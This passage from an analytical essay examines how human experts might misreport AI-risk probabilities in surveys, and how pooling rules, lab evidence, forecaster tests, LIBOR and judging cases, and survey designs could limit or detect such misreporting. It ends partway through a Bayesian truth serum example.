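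Switching to the median creates a different problem. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability that advanced AI arrives, the probability of a catastrophe if it does, and the product of the two.

| Forecaster | AI arrives | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Bob | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Carol | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 9% |

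Each forecaster's probabilities are consistent, but the medians are not, because 50% of 10% is 5%, not 9%. The analyst could publish 5% and ignore the last column. Bob, who believes the risk is 25%, could then report a 90% chance that AI arrives. This would raise the median in the first column to 90% and the published risk to 9%, which is closer to his own estimate.

Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another, as these do, an analyst can prevent manipulation only by giving up at least one of four properties of the pooling rule: it accepts every consistent set of answers, always returns a consistent result, treats respondents equally, and is neutral between competing sets of answers.

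Dietrich and List (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion for probabilities specifically, using fewer conditions, in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*. They require only that the pooling rule preserve unanimous opinions and that no one person dictate the result. Under any such rule, if a survey covers more than a single event and its negation, some respondent can sometimes pull one of the group's probabilities towards their own by lying.

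The proof has three steps. If nobody can manipulate the result, the group's probability for an event must depend only on the individual probabilities for that event, because otherwise someone could shift it by lying about a different event. An older theorem shows that the only coherent rules with this property that preserve unanimity are weighted averages. But respondents can manipulate a weighted average by exaggerating, unless one person has all the weight.

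Both theorems concern opportunities to manipulate. A respondent may not know enough about the other answers to exploit such an opportunity, or may prefer to tell the truth. Chambers and colleagues leave open whether a reasonable strategyproof rule for three or more outcomes exists when everyone has the same known attitude to risk.

Questions with a natural order are a useful exception. Laraki and Varloot consider events of the form "the outcome is no worse than this level", and questions about whether a catastrophe happens by 2030, 2050 or 2100 have the same structure. Taking the median separately at each date always gives a coherent result, because the medians can't fall as the dates get later if no respondent's own probabilities do. Respondents also can't pull the pooled probability for any date towards their own belief by lying.

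This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which also covers events such as a catastrophe between 2030 and 2050. The probability of that event is the difference between two medians, and respondents can still manipulate it. The exception is enough for policymakers who care only about the cumulative risk by each date.

Laraki and Varloot compare two rules of this type. The middlemost-cumulative rule takes the ordinary median at each level. When some experts are consistently more pessimistic than others, the result is one expert's forecast, regardless of how far away the others are. The proportional-cumulative rule gives each expert a proportional share of influence when they are certain of different outcomes. With equal weights, it amounts to using evenly spaced phantoms at each level, so it gives the same 20% as the strategic mean in the 100-person example.

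### What the game assumes about respondents

Chambers and colleagues assume that respondents know one another's beliefs and that the analyst doesn't. In a large survey, a respondent only has to guess whether the mean will be above or below their own belief, but that guess depends on how honest they think the others are.

In the 100-person population, suppose everyone expects the others to report sincerely and the mean to be 12.5%. The ten people who believe 15% would then report 100% to raise the mean, as would the twenty with higher estimates, and it would overshoot to 30%. If the analyst published that result and repeated the survey, the ten people at 15% would switch to 0 and the mean would settle at 20%. In a one-time survey, respondents have no chance to correct their guesses about what others will report. Under a strategyproof rule they don't need to guess, because sincere reporting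 is their best policy whatever the others do.

The game also covers only what individuals can achieve alone. Coordination matters less than one might expect, as long as all group members want the figure to match their own beliefs. Louis and colleagues show that the equilibrium under the mean holds even when any set of people can change their answers together. The median is similarly resistant. People above it can't raise it together, because their answers are already higher than the median. They would have to recruit someone from below it, who would then be helping to move the figure away from their own belief.

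A lack of coordination can even do harm. If all 100 people report 5% because that is the usual number, nobody acting alone can shift the median or the trimmed mean, whatever they believe. Louis and colleagues point out that any figure could persist this way, though they consider most of these outcomes implausible.

### Advocates, blocs and policy thresholds

The more serious failures occur when respondents don't want the published figure to match their belief. An advocate may believe the risk is 3% but want the figure to be as high as possible. That preference is still single-peaked, with its peak at 100%. A strategyproof rule gives the advocate no reason to hide that peak, so they report 100%, and the analyst learns what the advocate wants instead of what the advocate believes.

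The effect of advocates who push for the highest possible pooled figure depends on what they would otherwise have reported. Suppose everyone else in the 100-person population reports strategically, knowing that the estimates will be averaged. If the ten people who believe 60% become advocates, the mean stays the same because they were already reporting 100%. If the ten who believe 3% become advocates, they switch from 0 to 100% and the mean rises from 20% to 30%. People who want a lower mean can't offset this because they already report 0. If the pool used the median and everyone else reported sincerely, the same ten advocates would raise it from 4% to 7.5%.

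The median's guarantee against manipulation also doesn't cover members of a bloc who answer as a leader or employer asks, because they are no longer trying to bring the pooled figure closer to their own beliefs. The median limits the damage they can do only because each member counts once.

Policy thresholds can give people a reason to misreport even if they have no loyalty to a camp. If a government will act when the published risk reaches 5%, a respondent who believes 3% and agrees with that threshold has no reason to misreport under the median. But another respondent who also believes 3% may think that even a 1% risk justifies action. They disagree with the government about how cautious to be, not about the probability, and the survey lets them express that only by changing their number. If all ten people who believe 3% felt this way and reported 5%, their two-point exaggerations would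 raise the median from 4% to 5% and trigger the policy. Under the mean, three people who believe 15% could raise the result from an honest 12.5% to above a 15% threshold by reporting 100%.

If all respondents care only about whether the pooled estimate reaches the threshold for a policy, the survey becomes a vote on that policy. Supporters report 100% and opponents report 0%, so the mean equals the share of supporters. With a 10% threshold, a tenth of the respondents could trigger the policy against the wishes of the rest. If the median were used instead, about half would have to support it.

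### Experiments with mean and median voting

Economists have tested parts of this theory in the laboratory. They assign each participant a favourite outcome and pay them more the closer the group's result comes to it. The experimenter therefore knows exactly what a sincere answer would be, which nobody knows in a survey on AI risk.

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) put 120 participants into groups of five, and each group divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean. The other half used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and rescales the results to add up to 100. Participants knew only their own favourite division in some rounds and everyone's in others.

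| | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that exactly matched the participant's favourite | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Group results identical to those of fully sincere voting | 0% | 13.5% |

Participants quickly learned to exaggerate when votes were pooled by taking the mean. When they knew only their own favourite, about 21% of votes were sincere in the first round and about 2% in the fifth (excluding a case in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy). Over the whole experiment, 36% of votes under the mean rule matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and nearly half were at or close to it.

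The low rate of sincerity under the median is more surprising. Puppe and Rollmann found that about 60% of these votes were best replies to honest voting by the others, but most of those best replies were not sincere. A strategyproof rule like the median removes the reward for lying, but a participant whose vote can't change the result also loses nothing by lying. Participants who knew that they held the middle position were sincere 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others in the same rounds. Some participants said in a questionnaire that they had misreported to irritate the rest of the group.

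The normalised median isn't fully strategyproof either, because participants can exploit the rescaling. In one set-up, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which were rescaled to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could have got exactly that by proposing 35, 35 and 30, provided the others were sincere, but nobody found this strategy.

Louis and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which groups of five chose a single number. They compared the mean, the median and the "Olympic" mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers. Participants exaggerated about as much under the Olympic mean as under the mean, and became noticeably more sincere only under the median. In the published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) likewise conclude that people keep exaggerating strategically at all but the most extreme levels of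 trimming.

Evidence from professional judges looks more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe competitions, which judges mark out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the published result was the average of five judges' scores. The organisers then moved to six or seven judges and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country an average of 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards they gave 0.10 points less in men's events and 0.21 more in women's.

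Reputation may explain the difference from the laboratory results. The official results show which judge gave each deleted score. Krumer and colleagues suggest that a judge who wants to seem unbiased would try to give a score that counts. Named experts on a forecasting panel could feel the same pressure, unlike respondents to an anonymous survey. That pressure could also lead experts on AI risk to hide sincere but unusual beliefs, creating a new source of strategic reports.

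The laboratory rates probably overstate what would happen in a large survey. In the laboratory, a participant in a group of five controls a fifth of the mean and earns money from the result. One of the 1,321 authors who answered the first extinction question could have raised its mean by only 0.07 percentage points by reporting 100% instead of 5%. A motive that weak may not outweigh a mild preference for honesty. The prediction that almost everyone reports 0 or 100% is also wrong for some real groups. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, none of the 59 published answers was below 5% or above 95%.

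### Adversaries among honest experts

Everyone in the game is assumed to be strategic, whereas Guo and Kong assume that all but at most k adversaries tell the truth whatever the rule. They treat pooling as a contest between an analyst, who picks the rule, and an opponent, who picks the adversaries' answers and the hidden correlation among the honest answers. Without adversaries, the plain average is the best defence when the analyst measures error by absolute difference, and trimming becomes the best defence only when there are adversaries.

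The optimal rule for squared error is similar. Each expert in the model reports only "high" or "low", so the analyst counts the highs. The forecast stays at its minimum until the count exceeds k, then rises in a straight line until only k lows remain. A few adversaries therefore can't move the forecast when the honest experts all agree.

A larger survey doesn't help if the share of adversaries stays the same. Guo and Kong find that the unavoidable extra error depends on that share, not on the number of experts. When error is measured as the absolute difference, their bound on the error that adversaries add grows with γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is the share of adversaries. That quantity is four times as large at 25% as at 10%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches half.

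Their result is consistent with the finding that trimming fails to stop exaggeration, because the honest experts in their model never adjust their answers to the rule. Trimming is a reasonable defence when a survey has a few saboteurs and many sincere respondents, though the limits on their model still apply. If most respondents are trying to influence the pooled estimate, trimming changes the equilibrium but leaves nearly all the answers at 0 or 100%.

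A pooled estimate can be unreliable even if every respondent is honest. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study an analyst who receives truthful forecasts from two experts but doesn't know how their information is related. If their information could be correlated in any way, every rule has a worst-case regret of at least 0.25 in squared error, which the analyst can achieve by ignoring both experts and always answering 50%. If the experts' information is independent given the state of the world, a rule based on averaging log-odds reduces the worst case to 0.0255. Respondents who have adjusted their probabilities towards one another's, as many people do on AI risk, are far from meeting that condition.

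## Whether existing data can reveal misreporting

An exaggerated answer of 90% looks the same as a sincere one, and a whole set of answers can be just as ambiguous. If 80 out of 100 people say 5% and the other 20 say 90%, at least three explanations fit those answers.

| What respondents believe | Who misreports | Mean belief | Median belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 believe 5%, 20 believe 90% | Nobody | 22% | 5% |
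| All 100 believe 5% | 20 inflate | 5% | 5% |
| 40 believe 5%, 60 believe 90% | 40 deflate | 56% | 90% |

A bigger survey wouldn't help, because a million answers in the same proportions would fit all three accounts equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Inferring beliefs from the answers requires something from outside the survey, such as an assumed limit on the number of misreporters, a theory of how they behave, or a separate measure of what people believe.

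Economists have a well-developed theory of how biased experts behave, but it offers little hope of inferring their beliefs from what they report. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys this work, much of which builds on a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In the model, an expert knows something that the listener can't check and wants the listener to act as if the true value were higher. The listener knows this but can't correct for it with a fixed discount, because the expert would exaggerate more to offset it, so only vague messages remain believable.

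For example, suppose the listener initially considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the expert wants the listener's final estimate to be ten points too high. In the standard version of the model, the most informative outcome has just two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". The listener estimates 15% after the first and 65% after the second. An expert who believes exactly 30% wants the listener to think 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so experts switch messages at 30%. To learn even this much, the listener must know the size and direction of the bias. Valsecchi contrasts this work with the statistical literature on learning from experts' probabilities, which usually assumes that the experts are honest.

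### Tests of strategic experts

When a question resolves, the analyst can compare the forecast with the outcome. Economists have asked whether any such test can expose a forecaster whose only aim is to pass it. Most of their results concern charlatans, who know nothing and want to look informed, rather than experts who exaggerate. The results matter for exaggeration too, because if a charlatan can pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a forecaster reported a real belief.

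The best-known test is calibration, which checks whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run. But *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) recounts a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass, however events turn out, by randomizing forecasts in a suitable way.

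*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simpler example. A tester compares the forecaster with a fixed benchmark, and the forecaster passes if the events that occurred were more likely according to their forecast than according to the benchmark. With ten yes-or-no events, there are 1,024 possible records. The charlatan picks one at random, declares it impossible, and scales up the benchmark's probabilities for the other 1,023 so that they add up to 1. Each of those records is then slightly more likely under the charlatan's forecast than under the benchmark, so the charlatan fails only if the excluded record occurs, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

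If the tester allows every possible theory about how the events arise, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and hardly ever fails a true expert. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which chooses the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew those probabilities could pass almost every time by reporting them. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know them can randomise over reports in a way that passes almost as reliably, whatever the true probabilities are.

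Testers can sometimes escape this result by ruling out some theories in advance. Pomatto shows that a test can work if some weighted average of the permitted theories makes predictions far from those of every permitted theory. The tester then passes only forecasters who predict better than that average. But ruling out theories isn't always enough. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, consider events whose order carries no information, like tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. Even if everyone knows the events have this structure, a tester can screen out charlatans only with an infinite record of forecasts and outcomes.

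Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that no charlatan can be sure of passing, even when every theory is allowed. They don't claim that a charlatan would probably fail it.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that a tester can discredit strategic experts only if the experts are restricted to opinions that enough data would bring into agreement, given compatible starting points. Data on AI extinction will not bring opinions into agreement, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with both a 1% risk and a 50% risk.

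Comparing experts with each other is easier than testing one alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on reputation can identify which one in a fixed time. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each expert is calibrated given what the others predicted. But both methods need a long series of outcomes, and there is no reason to assume that anyone knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

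Another approach is to offer self-described experts a contract and see who accepts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) studies a contract in which the expert receives a payment, names the outcome they think least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs. If experts can't learn after signing, any contract that all of them would accept also attracts every charlatan. The contract becomes useful if experts can investigate after signing. In one example, a pilot study cuts the expert's chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. A charlatan can't run such a study, so a large enough penalty will make some of them decline, though no contract deters them all. Like scoring, this approach can't work for forecasts of extinction.

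### How an informed expert can exaggerate and still pass

Strategic reporting on AI risk is closest to the case where an expert knows the probabilities and wants to persuade. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) ask how far such an expert can depart from the truth and still be calibrated. Their example is a place where each day's weather matches the previous day's 80% of the time, so the honest forecast is an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They compare three sets of forecasts covering ten days.

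| Forecasts | How often it rained | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80% on five days, 20% on five | 4 of 5, and 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Blurred: 60% on five days, 40% on five | 3 of 5, and 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Extreme: 100% on five days, 0% on five | 4 of 5, and 1 of 5 | No |

Jain and Perchet prove that an expert can make forecasts less informative than the truth, but can't make them wrong on average. Outcomes can therefore expose a habitual exaggerator. If someone says 30% for each of a hundred unrelated events that actually have a 12% chance, about 12 will happen instead of 30, a gap far too large to be luck.

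A more careful exaggerator could hide overstated forecasts among understated ones. Suppose they give 5% for each of a hundred events, of which fifty have a true probability of 0.1% and fifty have 9.9%. About five will happen, so the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, although half of them overstate the risk fiftyfold. An expert exaggerating extinction risk doesn't even need to do this. They can build up an excellent record by answering honestly on every question that will resolve, and misreport only the extinction question, which nobody will score.

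### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Misreporting of small probabilities is hard to detect even when every question resolves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a thought experiment in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It compares a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except for rounding anything below 1% up to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the perfect forecaster would need a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

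Their reasoning can be checked in a few steps. Let ε be the floor of 0.01 and p the true probability. The two forecasters differ only when p is below ε, which is one event in a hundred. Averaged over all events, the exact forecaster's advantage per forecast is

logarithmic rule: ∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] dp ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

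For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, that advantage has to be about 1.645 times the standard error of the difference between the two average scores. Therefore

forecasts needed ≈ 1.645² × variance / advantage²

where the variance is that of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on one forecast each. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecast different events. Most of the variance then comes from luck that has nothing to do with the floor, such as one of them getting harder questions. They put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under both rules. The exact values are 0.25 for the logarithmic rule and 0.04 for the Brier score, and the difference between two independent scores has twice that variance. They also leave out constants such as the 1/4 in the first formula. With everything included, the answers are about two billion and two trillion.

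If both forecasters answer the same questions, as they would in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out. Their scores are identical on 99 questions in 100, and the variance of the difference between their scores falls to about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 under the Brier score.

| Scoring rule | Forecasts needed, different events | Forecasts needed, same events |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 2 billion | About 110,000 |
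| Brier | About 2 trillion | About 80,000 |

The usual way of comparing forecasters therefore requires around 100,000 questions. That is still too many for one person, who would need nearly thirty years to answer them at ten a day. The study of near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used 38 questions.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". Nearly all of the 110,000 questions don't help detect it, because the forecasters agree on them. Only about 1,100 concern events with a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events happen. A contest made up entirely of such questions would therefore need only about 1,100. If a forecaster says 1% for events that are really one in a million, about 300 independent questions would be enough, because if the true probability were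 1%, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event happening.

An insurer could test a forecaster's small probabilities against the outcomes of 300 unrelated rare events, but no comparable set of outcomes exists for AI ending humanity. Even if someone found that a forecaster never reported less than 1%, the motive would still be unclear. The forecaster might want to alarm people, might be avoiding the infinite penalty for a wrong 0%, or might not think in fractions of a percent.

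### Patterns in the answers

Analysts can look for suspicious patterns in survey answers even without outcomes to check them against. The most visible pattern in AI surveys is bunching at round numbers, such as the cluster of AI researchers' answers around 5%.

Respondents who want to move a median or cross a policy threshold would also choose particular numbers, but those would usually be round too. Rounding alone would produce a cluster of answers at 5% or 10%, so such a cluster isn't evidence of strategic reporting. A cluster at a number that isn't round would be more informative. If a government announced that it would act when the published risk reached 7%, and answers of 7% became common in the next survey, it would be reasonable to suspect strategic reporting. Even then, some respondents might have taken the announcement as a hint about what a sensible estimate is.

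The many answers of exactly 0% in the 2022 author survey are similarly ambiguous. Respondents divided 100% among several outcomes, so anyone who thought the worst one had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to write something like 49.9999% for another. Many respondents may have written 0% just to avoid awkward decimals.

A distribution with two humps, one near zero and one near certainty, could come from two camps exaggerating to move the average or from two groups who sincerely accept different arguments. The humps may also come from the scale the analyst uses to chart the answers. If sincere answers were spread evenly in log-odds between 0.1% and 99.9%, a log-odds chart would show no humps. On the ordinary percentage scale, about a third of the same answers would be below 10%, another third would be above 90%, and the rest would be spread thinly over the 80 points in between.

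Contradictions between a person's answers are better evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a respondent says there is a 50% chance that companies build a dangerous system, a 40% chance that it escapes control if they do, and a 30% chance that it then kills everyone. Together these imply a 6% risk of extinction by that route. If the same person gives 30% as their overall figure and can't name other routes, the answers contradict each other. Someone who exaggerates the overall figure because they expect journalists to quote only that number might well give these answers, but so might someone who never multiplied the probabilities. Sincere people often contradict themselves. In the dementia survey, for example, many respondents gave ranges that excluded their own first answer.

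Checks for contradictions also miss anyone who exaggerates consistently. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 can report 2% and 4%, and the later figure will still be higher than the earlier one.

Changes over time could suggest misreporting if people moved their numbers just before publication or a vote on regulation. But such moments usually come with news and argument, which can change sincere beliefs too. A fall in disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians can now serve as an anchor. In any future tournament that rewards people for predicting one another, participants may start from those medians and adjust only slightly. Their answers would then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI or tried to influence policy.

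### Conduct and bets

When people who state a high risk still save for retirement, this is weaker evidence of misreporting than critics sometimes suggest. A pension is useful in every future in which its owner survives, so even someone who expects a 50% chance of extinction has reason to keep one. A 20% risk of extinction over ten years is a reason to demand about 2.3% more interest a year on money locked away for that period, and a 5% risk is a reason to demand about 0.5% more. People's patience varies by more than the difference between these figures for ordinary reasons, so their savings can't show which of the two risks they believe in.

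It is also hard to tell from people's work whether the probabilities they report are sincere. Dario Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25% and runs a company that builds advanced AI. That would be consistent with a sincere estimate if he thinks others would build it anyway and take less care. A safety researcher who reports 50% and has devoted a career to the problem is acting consistently with that number, but the same career would also make sense for someone who privately believed 5%.

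A bet comes closer to a real test, although the sceptic has to pay in advance. The worried person takes the money now and pays back more later if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% should be willing to take $100 today and promise up to $125 in return. Someone who puts it at 5% should promise only about $105.

A refusal proves little, because the worried person may have no spare cash in ten years or may dislike betting. Acceptance isn't conclusive either, because a campaigner who believes the risk is 5% and promises $125 expects to lose only about $19, a low price for publicity. Insincerity would be expensive only if the bet were large, or if it were private and so brought no publicity.

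### What exposed the manipulation of LIBOR

Analysts have had more success detecting misreporting in fields where they could compare a person's statement with something that person didn't control. One example is the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, which Hou and Skeie describe as the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from one another for short periods without collateral. Each bank on a panel submitted its own figure, and the organisers averaged the middle half. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result.

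The LIBOR procedure resembled an expert survey with a trimmed mean, but a bank's borrowing costs also affect prices in other markets. The price of a credit default swap, which insures against the bank failing to pay its debts, rises when investors think lending to it has become riskier. On 29 May 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that several banks were submitting figures significantly lower than their swap prices implied. It suggested that they wanted to avoid looking desperate for cash. The newspaper acknowledged that its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying" (quoted in *Libor manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012).

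The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle, whose abstract appears in *LIBOR Economics* (2012), also found banks' submissions hard to reconcile with observable measures of their costs, including what the same bank submitted for other currencies. They predicted that banks trying to move the rate would bunch their submissions around the edges of the middle half, because the organisers averaged only that half. These edges moved with the market and weren't usually round numbers, so bunching there was far stronger evidence of misreporting than a cluster of answers at 5% in a survey on AI risk.

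These patterns helped start official investigations, according to Competition Policy International's *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, but the proof came from messages between employees. Barclays was fined $450 million in June 2012 for trying to manipulate the rate both up and down over at least four years. In an exchange reproduced in McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*, a trader asks for the three-month rate to be "as high as possible today". The employee who submits the rate offers 5.37, and the trader replies that 5.36 is fine. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point is too small for a comparison with swap prices to reveal a false report.

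Researchers still can't say exactly what LIBOR would have been if the banks had been honest. *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2024) estimated a model of why banks misreport and obtained only a lower bound on the honest rate. Swap prices are also an imperfect benchmark, because borrowing costs depend on how scarce cash is as well as on the risk of default. *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies* therefore models the banks' incentives to misreport when it separates the effect of scarce cash from that of default risk.

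AI risk has no equivalent of the swap price, because no market insures against extinction and no other figure is tied to what a respondent privately believes. Messages like the ones at Barclays, such as a campaign's organisers asking supporters to report a particular number, would be strong evidence of misreporting, but an analyst who has only the survey answers won't see them.

### Judges who favour their own country

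Nationalistic judging, best known from figure skating, is a closer parallel to expert opinion because a good performance has no market price. Each judge's score can instead be compared with the scores that the other judges, mostly from other countries, gave the same run. In the freeski competitions described earlier, judges gave men from their own country 0.43 points more than their colleagues did, on a 100-point scale.

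A bias that small can't be detected in a single score. If judges' marks for the same run typically differ from the panel's average by three points, an analyst would need about 200 scores for compatriots to distinguish a bias of 0.43 from chance. The freeski study had more than 29,000 scores in total. Each judge also scored many foreign athletes, so the researchers could separate favouritism from a tendency to score everyone generously.

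A judge who favours a compatriot may still be sincere, since they might admire the style taught at home. But the bias in men's events disappeared after the organisers began to discard the highest and lowest scores. Sincere admiration shouldn't depend on how the organisers calculate the average, so at least part of the original bias was probably strategic. However, other things may have changed at the same time, including which judges were on the panels.

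Surveys on AI risk lack both of these advantages. A respondent typically gives one estimate of AI risk, so an analyst can't compare it with dozens of similar estimates in which that person has no stake. The tournament came closest, because its participants also estimated nuclear and biological risks, but someone can sincerely think that AI is more dangerous than either. The organisers of the main surveys also haven't changed the pooling rule in a way that would show whether respondents react to it. To find out, researchers would have to run an experiment that varies respondents' incentives.

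## Survey designs that could measure or discourage misreporting

Survey organisers who plan ahead can create the comparison that existing data lack. The simplest way is to randomly vary people's reasons to misreport and see whether their answers change. Organisers can also try to reward honest answers, but this is much harder when nobody will ever learn the right answer.

### Anonymous and named answers

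Organisers could tell a random half of the respondents that their answers will appear under their names, and guarantee the other half anonymity. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold the same beliefs on average and make similar errors. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is the effect of being named. The organisers should assign people to a half only after they have agreed to take part under either condition. Otherwise people with unpopular views might drop out of the named half, creating a selection effect.

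This experiment doesn't measure all strategic reporting. Anonymity removes the incentive to look sensible or loyal, but not the incentive to alarm ministers. If campaigners add 20 points to their answers whether or not they are named, the two halves will match.

A second experiment could isolate the effect of wanting to move the published figure. Before the survey, the organisers would randomly assign respondents to two equal groups. They would tell one group that its answers will go into the published estimate, and the other that its answers will only help to test the questionnaire. Both statements would have to be true. A difference between the groups' answers beyond what chance would explain would suggest strategic rather than expressive reporting.

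Both experiments need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of anonymous respondents would answer "at least 50%", and 15% of named respondents would. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each half is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 10%, p₂ is 15% and p̄ is their average. This gives about 685 people per half, or 1,370 in total. The table shows what smaller surveys could detect.

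| People in each half | Smallest rise from 10% that the survey would probably detect | Comparable survey |
|---|---|---|
| 685 | To 15% | AI authors, first extinction question (1,321 people) |
| 150 | To 22% | An expert panel of 300 |
| 30 | To 41% | 2026 Summit on Existential Security (59 people) |

Only the author survey is nearly large enough. Comparing means takes somewhat fewer people, about 390 per half to detect a five-point difference if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the author survey. But misreporting in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean. If being named leads a tenth of respondents to add 20 points and another tenth to subtract 20, the mean doesn't change.

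It therefore helps to compare the whole distribution of answers. If the share answering "at least 50%" rises from 10% to 15% when respondents are named, being named changes the answers of at least 5% of people. The true share could be much larger, because some changes cancel out and others don't cross the 50% line.

Asking the same people twice, once anonymously and once by name, would reduce the number of respondents needed. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.9, about 40 people would be enough to detect a five-point shift. However, people remember their first answer and like to be consistent. The analyst would also have to match each person's two answers, so the first wouldn't really be anonymous.

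### Paying for correct answers

Political scientists have varied the incentives on questions that do have known answers. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) tested whether small payments would change what Democrats and Republicans say about political facts. As an example of partisan differences, they note that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton.

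In the first experiment, everyone answered the same questions, but one group also entered a raffle for a gift card. According to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), their chance of winning depended on how many questions they got right. The second experiment also offered some people money for admitting that they didn't know. Without that payment, someone who has no idea of the right answer loses almost nothing by picking the one that flatters their party.

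Paying people for correct answers shrank partisan gaps by an average of about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013). Those averages cover only the questions on which the parties disagreed without payment. Matthew Graham found a smaller average reduction, of a quarter, across 44 studies.

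Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent differences in belief may be "more illusory than real". Marginal Revolution goes further, taking the result as evidence that respondents don't believe what they say. But payment may lead people to give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. A Republican who distrusts official unemployment figures could still state them to win a gift card. The paid answer would then be less sincere than the unpaid one, and the experiment would overstate how much people misreport without payment.

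Organisers can't pay respondents for the correct probability of extinction, but they could pay a random half of them for correct answers to questions about AI that can already be checked, such as whether a model passed a particular test or whether an incident happened as reported. If worried and unworried researchers' answers were closer together in the paid half than in the unpaid half, that would suggest that some researchers slant their factual answers to suit their side, though it wouldn't show how much they slant their estimates of extinction.

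### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

Several schemes try to reward honesty by paying respondents according to how their answers compare with other people's. Strategyproof pooling rules, by contrast, only remove the gain from lying. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 such payment schemes and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using any in science, policy or business yet.

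*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that the theory behind these schemes assumes respondents care only about the payment and not about how anyone uses their answers. This assumption is a more basic problem for surveys of AI risk, because strategic respondents by definition care how others use their answers.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent picks one of a fixed set of answers and predicts what share of the other respondents will pick each one. Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues give the score of a respondent who picks answer k as

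score = ln(x̄ₖ / ŷₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who picked answer k, ŷₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this respondent's prediction for answer j. The first term, the information score, is high when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions.

For example, suppose the question is whether the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 10%. Everyone on a large panel starts by thinking that the share of members who privately believe "yes" is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. Each member treats their own view as a clue about the others' views. Someone who believes "yes" becomes 80% confident that the share is 40%, and predicts that 34% of the panel will say "yes". Someone who believes "no" becomes 40% confident that the share is 40%, and predicts that 22% will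 say "yes".

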